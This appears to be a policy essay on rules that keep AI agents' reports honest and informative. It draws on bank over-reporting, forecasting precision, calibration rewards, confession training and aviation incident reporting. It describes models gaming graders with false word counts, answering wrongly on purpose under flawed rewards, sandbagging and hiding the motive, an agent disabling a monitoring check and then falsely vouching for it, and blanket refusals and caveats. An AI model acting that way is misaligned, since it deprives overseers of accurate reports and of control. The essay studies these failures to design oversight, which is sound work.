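A bank will report a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of the report. Suppose that 10 of 200 transactions are money laundering and that the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. On average, 28 transactions will look suspicious, and nine of those will be laundering. One of the 172 that look clean will be laundering too. If a report costs the bank $10 and the government uncovers the truth about one in ten unreported transactions, the bank will report all 200 once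 the fine exceeds $17,200.

The investigators then know no more than if the bank had reported nothing. In Takáts's model, as fines increase, the share of laundering they prosecute first rises, then falls back to what it would be with no reports at all.

For an AI developer, the cost c of adding a caveat is close to zero. If caveats protect the developer from penalties, even a small fine could lead it to add blanket caveats. In this respect, an AI developer is more likely than a bank to over-warn.

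The American data that Takáts collected are consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed increasingly convinced that they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the attacks of September 2001 changed the priorities of both banks and investigators, so prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons.

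Evidence from Italy is less favourable to the model. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used Bank of Italy data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Unlike a fine for a missed case, an inspection may also teach a bank what to look for. Pressure to report can therefore sometimes produce better reports.

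Takáts's result also depends on the assumption that a bank can't convey how suspicious each transaction is. If the bank could attach an accurate probability to each of the 200 reports, investigators could start with the most suspicious, and the extra reports would do little harm. An AI system can easily attach a probability to each report, so the loss would come from a rule or training method that led it to use the same vague words in every report.

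### What a vague word costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and measures how much accuracy is lost through such wording.

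The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers gave their forecasts as percentages, which the researchers rounded to imitate the wording of intelligence reports. "We judge that" implies only that something is probably true, so it divides the scale from 0 to 100% into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and a list of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely" divides it into seven. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, so with two bins a forecast of 98% became 75%.

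The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, here the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The table gives the average increase in the score after rounding.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
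| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, and their median loss with two bins was 141.7%. Their percentages are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero, so even a small increase was proportionally large. Seven bins preserved nearly all the accuracy of the group as a whole. An overseer therefore loses little when a speaker of ordinary skill uses a short list of phrases with fixed meanings, but loses a great deal when the speaker uses a single phrase such as "we judge that".

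The earlier example of 100 reports, in which the agent's confidence ranged from 60% to 99%, shows how the same loss could arise with AI. If the agent states its true confidence in each report, the engineer's average Brier score is 0.068. If it writes "probably" on all of them, the engineer can do no better than treat each as 91% likely to be true, the average confidence. The score then rises about 20%, to 0.081. Nearly three-quarters of that increase comes from the ten reports in which the agent is 60% confident, which are the ones the engineer most needs to check.

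Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helps most with very rare events. An overseer concerned with catastrophes would therefore lose useful information if an AI said only "very unlikely", which could mean either a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-10,000 chance that an agent has disabled an alarm. But precise numbers help only if the speaker can justify them. Rounding estimates close to 0 or 100% from ordinary forecasters slightly improved the median score, which suggests that some forecasters were overconfident.

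The researchers did the rounding, so the results don't show how forecasters would have chosen their words or how readers would have understood them. The forecasts also concerned events an average of 76 days away, whereas the coding agent mostly reports on work it has already done. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be worth at least as much for statements about the past or present, but they had no data to test this.

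### How informative AI hedges are now

Overseers can lose only the information that reports now give them, and AI systems' hedges give them little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with public weights: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that did not identify its main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief".

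Two of the researchers graded the answers and classified their wording. An answer counted as hedged if it used phrases such as "I think" or "might", but not if it used only weaker qualifiers such as "likely". The researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the hedges were those that an ordinary user would see.

When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to complete questions. Across both kinds of question, 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

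These figures imply that the models gave about 1,170 answers and hedged about 200 of them. An overseer who checked those 200 would find about 128 errors, compared with 89 in 200 answers chosen at random. If the models had hedged only when they were wrong, all 200 would be errors. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one is worded more doubtfully 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

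The study tested five models, none of them commercial, and their results varied. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%. The researchers also changed 247 labels after finding that both markers had counted many requests for clarification as errors.

If a strict rule led models like these to hedge every answer, their overseers would at first lose only a weak signal. In the longer run, they would also miss out on the much more detailed information that selective, accurate hedging could provide. The experiments on stated penalties suggest that models already have more information about their own reliability than their answers convey. A rule that rewarded blanket hedging would give developers little reason to turn that information into useful warnings.

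### What people do with a hedge

An accurate hedge is useful only if the reader responds to it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A human helper sees a pattern and tells an AI worker which pieces to place, but only the AI sees the available pieces. If the helper asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the AI may choose the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked them to judge the AI's choices from the helper's point of view.

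People who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge when they knew the placement was wrong. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong placements, but still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

The benefit depended on who decided when to hedge. The model's own uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and when hedges followed that uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Before the researchers rewrote the messages, the AI also often just repeated the helper's ambiguous words, which hid the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

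The form of a hedge can also affect whether people check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which an AI marked the uncertainty in its answers at different levels of detail. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marks on the relations that an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of looking for independent evidence. An overseer who did the same would be more likely to miss errors if the system's hedges were inaccurate.

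Hedges may also do little to lower people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence on a 7-point scale, averaging about 5.9 when the AI indicated high certainty and 5.6 when it indicated low certainty.

Standard disclaimers seem to have even less effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without. Placing the disclaimer more prominently made no statistically significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some took the AI's disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the passage more. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the question about influence was a poor measure, since people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12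 out of 5 on average even when the passage had no disclaimer.

### False reassurance and honest refusal

A supporter of strict rules could accept all of these losses and still prefer silence to false reassurance. False reassurance stops people from looking, but a refusal shows that the question is still open. Overseers can also count refusals and ask for explanations, but they can't count false reassurances that nobody has caught.

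Experiments suggest that people give up their doubts when an AI offers an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could withhold an answer if they were unsure. They almost stopped withholding answers when they could consult an AI, even in a version with 310 people where all the AI's answers were wrong. Paying them for accuracy didn't restore their caution, and the AI's advice nearly doubled their reported confidence. If the AI had declined to answer, more of them would presumably have kept their doubts.

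Whether silence is better depends on how much the overseer inspects. Suppose that 5 of 100 modules each contain a fault that will lead to 1,000 hours of lost work if nobody finds it. Inspecting a module takes one hour and always reveals a fault. The agent correctly reports four of the faults but wrongly says the fifth faulty module is sound. The engineer inspects only the four modules that the agent reported, so inspections and lost work total 1,004 hours.

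If the agent is silent, the engineer has to choose which modules to inspect at random. Inspecting all 100 is far better, at 100 hours, but inspecting only 20 leaves four faults undiscovered on average and brings the total to 4,020 hours, which is far worse. The silent agent is better only if the engineer inspects at least 82 modules.

The agent's mistakes in that calculation are accidents. If it instead vouches for all five faulty modules, either because it is hiding the faults or because it fails to recognise the kind of mistake that caused them, an engineer who trusts it loses 5,000 hours. Silence is then better even if the engineer inspects only one module. The argument for accepting silence is therefore strongest for systems that consistently mislead overseers about the greatest dangers, the behaviour that the Beijing red line forbids.

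Overseers can see a refusal, but that helps them less if refusals become routine. Drug alerts are visible too, and doctors still override them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could have prevented harm. An engineer who receives two refusals a month will probably look into both, but one who receives 150 will have to ignore most of them and may stop noticing when the agent declines a question it usually answers.

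When an AI refuses to report, overseers cannot always get the answer by inspection. There may be nothing to inspect, as with questions about what the agent concluded from its own tests, or the overseer may be a treaty inspector with no access to the developer's systems at all. Overseers are then left with what they believed before, and must either halt the system or let it continue without the information. Halting it after every refusal would be expensive, so they would be under pressure to let it continue.

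Inspection also fails when the overseer has to act before it could finish. Suppose the engineer sees a large volume of data leaving the company's network at 3 a.m. and asks the agent whether it started a backup. The engineer has a few minutes to decide whether to cut the connection, which would interrupt service to the company's customers. "Probably, but I am only 85% sure" would be a useful reply. But a penalty of 9 would set the confidence threshold at 90%, which would give the agent a reason to withhold it.

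Finally, when honest systems often refuse to answer, a dishonest system's refusals are harder to notice. If honest agents typically decline to report on 5 of 200 changes, an agent that declines on 60 stands out, and its developer will probably investigate. If a strict rule leads every agent to decline on 60, a dishonest agent can include the changes it wants to conceal among its 60 without attracting attention. An engineer with time to inspect only 20 of those would have a one-in-three chance of examining any particular concealed change.

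## Which rules would keep AI reports both honest and informative?

An overseer benefits most when an agent expresses doubt in the cases that really are doubtful and not in others. A good rule therefore has to make selective, accurate reporting a better choice for the developer than blanket caution. Rule-makers could lower the confidence an agent needs before a claim is worth making, or reward replies that fall between a flat claim and silence. All the options cost money to enforce, and developers could exploit each of them.

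### A duty to answer

The most direct way to discourage silence is to penalize it. A regulator could publish a list of questions that an agent must answer after every change, such as whether any monitoring check has stopped working, which files the agent could not open and which tests it skipped. With a fixed list, nobody has to decide afterwards how much the agent should have said. A program can also easily detect missing answers.

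But a penalty for silence also lowers the confidence an agent needs before asserting something. If a falsehood loses 49 points and silence loses 20, an agent that is only 60% sure the check runs does best to assert that it does. A rule that requires an answer therefore has to allow replies between yes and no, such as a probability, or "I don't know" with a description of the missing evidence.

Developers could also train agents to give narrow answers. An agent asked whether it disabled the check can truthfully say no if a setting in somebody else's file disabled it. A question about the software itself, such as whether an alarm sounds when an agent copies a file, leaves less room for such answers. The regulator could also require evidence with each answer, such as the log of a test alarm.

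Bottman and Oblomkov tested a reward of this kind on a logic task in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A program can check a proof of either answer. When models were rewarded only for answers with a valid proof, they gave the honest answer on 90 to 99.5% of the problems in which the conclusion did not follow. For many questions about software, only one answer can be proved, so this reward would cover only part of the list.

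A fixed list also misses whatever its writers did not foresee. Danish aviation law reduces this problem by requiring both pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous events. If a controller doesn't report a near miss, the pilot still might, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that the controller keeps immunity only by reporting the event too. Similarly, a second AI system could read the coding agent's activity logs and report events the agent left out. This would help less if the same developer had trained both systems to overlook the same things.

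### Probabilities in place of caveats

"Possibly" would satisfy many duties to answer without telling the engineer anything. A regulator could instead require a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives speakers their best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is one such rule, and lower scores are better. If the agent states a probability c for a statement that has a probability p of being true, the average score is

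$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2 = p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how much the agent knows. The term (c − p)² is zero when the agent states its true confidence and grows the more the agent overstates or understates it.

Hedging every report is an easy way for an agent to protect itself under a strict rule, but this scoring penalises it. An agent that writes "50%" on every report gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, whatever the facts turn out to be. An agent that states 99% and is right 99% of the time gets an average penalty of about 0.01. In the earlier example of 100 reports, the average penalty for honest probabilities was 0.068, so writing "50%" on all of them would nearly quadruple it.

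The scoring rule is closely related to the error penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study schemes that pay f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that a scheme encourages both accuracy and honest confidence only if it amounts to a weighted sum of error penalties at many thresholds, apart from fixed amounts. A threshold t corresponds to an error penalty of t/(1 − t). With a weight w(t) on each threshold,

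$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

An agent that states a confidence of c is in effect answering at every threshold below c and staying silent at every threshold above it. A single fine puts all the weight on one threshold, so the engineer learns only whether the agent's confidence exceeds that threshold. If each threshold t instead has weight 2(1 − t), the total score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score.

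Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward. The questions required facts from two paragraphs, and for some questions the researchers removed one or both. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence. The error was 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct and 0.03 for theirs, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% against 62.1%). On unrelated question sets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but an engineer should still be wary of the model's stated confidence on subjects outside its training.

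If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly false and stating 0% confidence in it. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on easy maths problems was 0.03%, compared with 95% for a model trained only to be correct. Models trained on such flawed rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is as uninformative as not answering.

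Adding one point for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. An honest agent with probability p of being right then scores p² on average, which is never below the 0 it could get from a deliberate error. But if the rule counts the Brier score twice, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the agent does better to get hard questions wrong on purpose. Tan and colleagues found this pattern on questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. The doubled score hardly affected accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so a regulator could not easily predict the effect of a small mistake in the formula.

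Overseers can also close the loophole by writing the statement themselves. If the engineer asks for the probability that the check still runs, the agent can't substitute a statement it knows to be false. The agent could still make its report accurate by changing the outcome, for instance by disabling the check and then stating 0%, so the developer has to reward working software separately.

The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in the small probabilities stated for rare disasters. If the chance that a change has disabled the alarm is 0.01% and the agent states 1%, the exaggeration adds only 0.0001 to its average score. A logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would add nearly 100 times as much. Some of Tan and colleagues' schemes penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which would suit a regulator worried about false reassurance. In their tests, models trained on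 these schemes were generally less overconfident, but the most cautious scheme reduced accuracy on the easy questions in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

Grading probabilities requires many outcomes that somebody can check. One false report at 99% confidence loses the agent 0.98 points but doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest agent will make about one such error in every 100 reports. Suppose an auditor checks 100 reports marked "99%" and objects if at least four are false. A well-calibrated agent would fail this test about 2% of the time, and an agent that was right only 95% of the time would fail about 74% of the time. To save work, the engineer could check one report in 20 at random and multiply its score by 20. The average incentive stays the same as long as the agent can't predict which reports the engineer will choose. These methods don't work for questions about what the agent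 privately concluded or what it would do in a situation that never arises.

A legislator would also have to stop treating "95% likely" as a breach whenever the 5% case occurs.

### Caveats that name the problem

American judges often accept vague warnings, which gives companies a reason to write them. A rule on AI reports could instead let a caveat excuse a false statement only if the caveat named what went wrong.

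Suppose the agent is 85% confident that the check runs, and 14 of the 15 percentage points of doubt concern a settings file it could not open. If a correct claim earns 1 point, an error loses 49 and silence scores zero, a flat claim that the check runs loses 6.5 points on average. If the agent names the unopened file as a caveat, the penalty applies only in the remaining 1% of cases, and the claim gains 0.36 points on average. Naming the file is then better than staying silent, as long as the effort of writing the caveat counts for less than 0.36 points. A vague caveat such as "Configuration and other factors may affect monitoring" would not protect the agent from the penalty.

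An adjudicator could test whether a caveat is specific by checking if it would fit ten other reports from the same month equally well. If it would, it is boilerplate. Software can do much of this by comparing wording across reports, as accounting researchers did with companies' risk warnings. Checking whether the cause of error named in a caveat was the real one requires an investigation, but only for reports that turn out to be false.

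An AI agent can write 200 specific caveats as easily as one, so a developer could train it to list every file in the project as a possible source of error. A cap of three caveats would prevent this, but an agent with four real doubts would have to leave one out. A more flexible rule would make the agent divide its total doubt among the possible causes of error it names. If it is 95% sure of a claim and names 200 equally likely causes, each gets 0.025%, and the engineer can see that the list is padding.

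Some honest doubts don't come from a specific problem. An agent may be only 85% sure that a change works because changes of that type often break something. A rule that accepted only specific caveats would push the agent back towards silence, so the rule should accept a probability as an alternative.

### Error rates over many reports

A regulator could judge an agent by the share of its reports that are false and ignore single errors. The adjudicator's mistakes would then do much less damage, because the regulator could allow for them when setting the limit. If 3% of reports are false and the adjudicator wrongly judges 2% of the true ones to be false, the measured rate is just under 5%. To enforce a true limit of 3%, the regulator could set the measured limit at 5%.

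Evans and colleagues suggest having adjudication bodies rule on statements people challenge and separate certification bodies assess whole systems. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate was below 1%, a certifier would have to check about 300 random reports and find no errors. It would have to repeat the check after any substantial change to the model.

The certifier can sample only answers to questions that overseers asked, so that developers can't lower the error rate by having the agent volunteer obvious truths. It should also require the agent to answer a minimum share of those questions, because an agent could otherwise pass by answering only a few easy ones.

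More worryingly, a deceptive agent could stay within the limit on its error rate and still choose which reports to falsify. A limit of 5% on 200 reports allows ten false ones, and all ten could be about monitoring. A separate limit for monitoring reports would help only if there were enough of them to measure the rate reliably. If the agent makes ten such reports a month and each has a one in five chance of being false, it will still make no false ones in about 11% of months. Limits on error rates therefore work better for routine reports than for the few on which safety depends.

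### Strict liability for a few reports

For those few, a strict rule may be the right choice. Suppose the penalty of 49 applies only to flat assurances that the copying alarm works, and that ten of the agent's 200 monthly changes could affect it. The agent gives an assurance only when it is at least 98% confident, and the engineer inspects the rest by hand. The engineer has time for 20 inspections and would need to do at most ten. Silence does little harm here because the engineer can follow up every refusal, which would be impossible if the rule covered all 200 changes.

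An inspector with no access to the software would gain less from even this narrow rule.

An adjudicator would review perhaps ten reports a month, so they could fully investigate any false assurance. It would be harder to keep the penalty from affecting the agent's other reports, which would require a training method that lets the model follow a different threshold for each kind of question.

The agent could avoid the rule by classifying a change as irrelevant to monitoring. The engineer can have a program, rather than the agent, flag every change to certain files. Changes to other files can also disable the alarm, so the program should trigger a test alarm after a random sample of those changes.

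### Liability for fault

A negligence rule gives a careful agent little reason to withhold a useful answer. The difficulty in applying Evans and colleagues' "negligent falsehood" standard is deciding which falsehoods a system should have recognised. For the same problem in aviation, the safety group GAIN Working Group E describes a "substitution test", in which investigators consider whether somebody with comparable experience and qualifications would have behaved differently. With AI, an adjudicator can actually run the test by giving the same task to several comparable systems and counting how many mention the locked settings file. A developer could respond by training its agent to look at less evidence, so that it never learns anything that contradicts its answers. The test would reveal this unless every developer did the same, which is one reason to raise the minimum standard over time,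 as Evans and colleagues propose. They also advise against tying judgments strongly to precedent, which might slow the kind of copying that spread boilerplate among companies.

### Rewarding confessions

A rule-maker or developer can also protect certain reports from penalties altogether. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that does this. After the model answers a user, a further message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the result never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task can say so without being penalised for the admission.

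OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so it must have concealed more than 4.4% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same grader judged the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

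*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model that cheats might still confess. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. When the model has to confess, a denial may also fool the grader half the time, but a true admission is easy to support, because the model can point to the trick it used. If the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it. In terms of the penalty formula, the model is almost certain of its claim, loses no points for making it, and loses points for leaving it out.

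Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference where the model had behaved well, but where it had misbehaved, it became more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction and less likely to write only that it was unsure. So the method reduced hedging where an overseer would most want a clear answer.

The result was worse in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The model read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Afterwards it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer would have missed the motive, which matters much more than the errors.

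Honesty about small matters may carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned about sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them.

Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, because a model keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that it used relatively little computation and data. Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion. The coding agent is also confused when it doesn't know that a locked file has switched off the check, and it could confess at most that it never read the file. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer everything the developer asks and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about.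 In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning did better than one that read its confession.

The obvious way to game a confession is to admit to possible failures every time, which would turn it into another blanket caveat. OpenAI's grader also scores whether the model is right when it reports that it complied, so a false admission should lose points. But the rewards need careful balancing. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded small models too much for reporting bugs, the models called about half of all correct functions buggy.

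A developer might also stop asking for confessions if a regulator could use them as evidence. Protecting them in training would then be of little use without legal protection, which aviation has tried.

### Reporting without punishment in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers who report a near miss may be admitting that they broke a rule. The United States created a system to collect such reports after a 1974 airliner crash near Washington killed 92 people (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes violations, but NASA receives the reports as a third party (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). The FAA is not allowed to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it can waive a penalty for someone who filed one (NASA, 2021).

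The system averaged about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA. That growth is poor evidence of how immunity affects reporting, because there is no count from before the system existed and far more people now fly.

Denmark is a better comparison. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. According to Christensen, the number of reports had halved by 1998 compared with 1996. Controllers were also keeping quiet about aircraft that came too close together because they feared punishment.

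In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that requires people to report incidents and makes it an offence to break the confidentiality of their reports. Anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it, and anyone who fails to report can be fined. According to SKYbrary, the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

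GAIN Working Group E records that reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Pilots' reports rose by over 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

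The law changed three things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from immunity and how much from the duty to report. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality matters separately, since publicity alone seems to have halved reporting. More reports also don't guarantee more safety. The reports drew attention to private pilots who strayed onto runways, and the authority ran a campaign about it in late 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 9 in 2006, but the fall could mean fewer incidents or less reporting.

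A similar law for AI would exempt a developer from fines for a deception that its own system had disclosed, if the developer reported it promptly and fixed the cause. European guidance for air traffic regulators, *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, recommends separating the body that collects reports from the one that imposes penalties, and it rejects blanket immunity. California has already adopted part of the Danish approach. It fines large developers that fail to report a model's deception but does not make the deception itself an offence.

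A developer could abuse immunity by knowingly releasing a deceptive system and then reporting it to avoid punishment. The Danish exception for gross negligence addresses this, and a regulator could add another for repeated failures. Immunity should cover only the report, so that regulators can still use evidence from other sources.

The difference between a controller and an AI agent is harder to overcome. Danish employers may retrain a controller who reports a mistake, as long as they don't do it as a punishment, but retraining is the only way to punish an AI agent. If the developer used an agent's confessions to find misbehaviour and then trained the agent to stop misbehaving, the agent might learn to stop confessing instead.

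Somebody also has to read the reports. In Denmark, a specialist classifies every aviation report, and the air traffic service allows up to ten weeks for a written report on a serious incident. Denmark had only about 1,700 registered aircraft. A company with thousands of coding agents would need software to sort their self-reports, and that software would make mistakes too.

### The monitoring check under each rule

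Suppose again that the coding agent is 85% confident that the monitoring check runs, and that nearly all its doubt is about a settings file it could not open. In fact, a setting in that file has switched the check off. The table shows the reply that would serve the agent best under each rule. Where a rule penalizes false statements, the penalty is 49.

| Rule | Best reply for the agent | Does the engineer learn where to look? | What an adjudicator must find out |
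|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, no penalty for silence | "I cannot comment." | Only if the agent seldom refuses | Nothing |
| Duty to answer yes or no, 20 points for silence | "The check still runs." | No, and the reply is false | Whether the check ran |
| Graded probability | "It is 85% likely that the check runs." | Partly: how doubtful it is, but not why | Whether the check ran, over many such reports |
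| Specific caveats | "It runs, unless the settings file I could not open switches it off." | Yes | Whether that file was the cause |
| Limit on the error rate | "The check still runs," if there is room under the limit | No | The error rate in a random sample |
| Strict liability for monitoring reports only | "I cannot give an assurance." | Yes, because the engineer inspects every such refusal | Whether any flat assurance was false |
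| Negligence | A reply that mentions the file, or a request for access | Yes | What a comparable system would have done |
| Protected confession | "The check still runs," then an admission that it did not read the file | Yes, if the engineer reads the confession | Whether the confession matches the logs |

A duty to answer works best here when the agent must give a probability and a specific caveat. The agent would reply that the check is 85% likely to run and that almost all the doubt concerns one file, which the engineer could open to settle the matter. A duty to answer only yes or no works worst, because it produces a false assurance that the strict rule would have prevented.

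The comparison changes if the agent itself switched off the check and wants to hide that. It would state 99% and name no file, and neither the score nor the caveat rule would expose the lie unless somebody checked that report. A confession might expose it, but the sandbagging test suggests that the agent could leave out its motive. Only ten changes a month could affect the alarm, so the engineer can trigger a test alarm after each one, whatever the agent replies. The tests would catch the lie within a day and supply some of the verified outcomes that a scoring rule needs.
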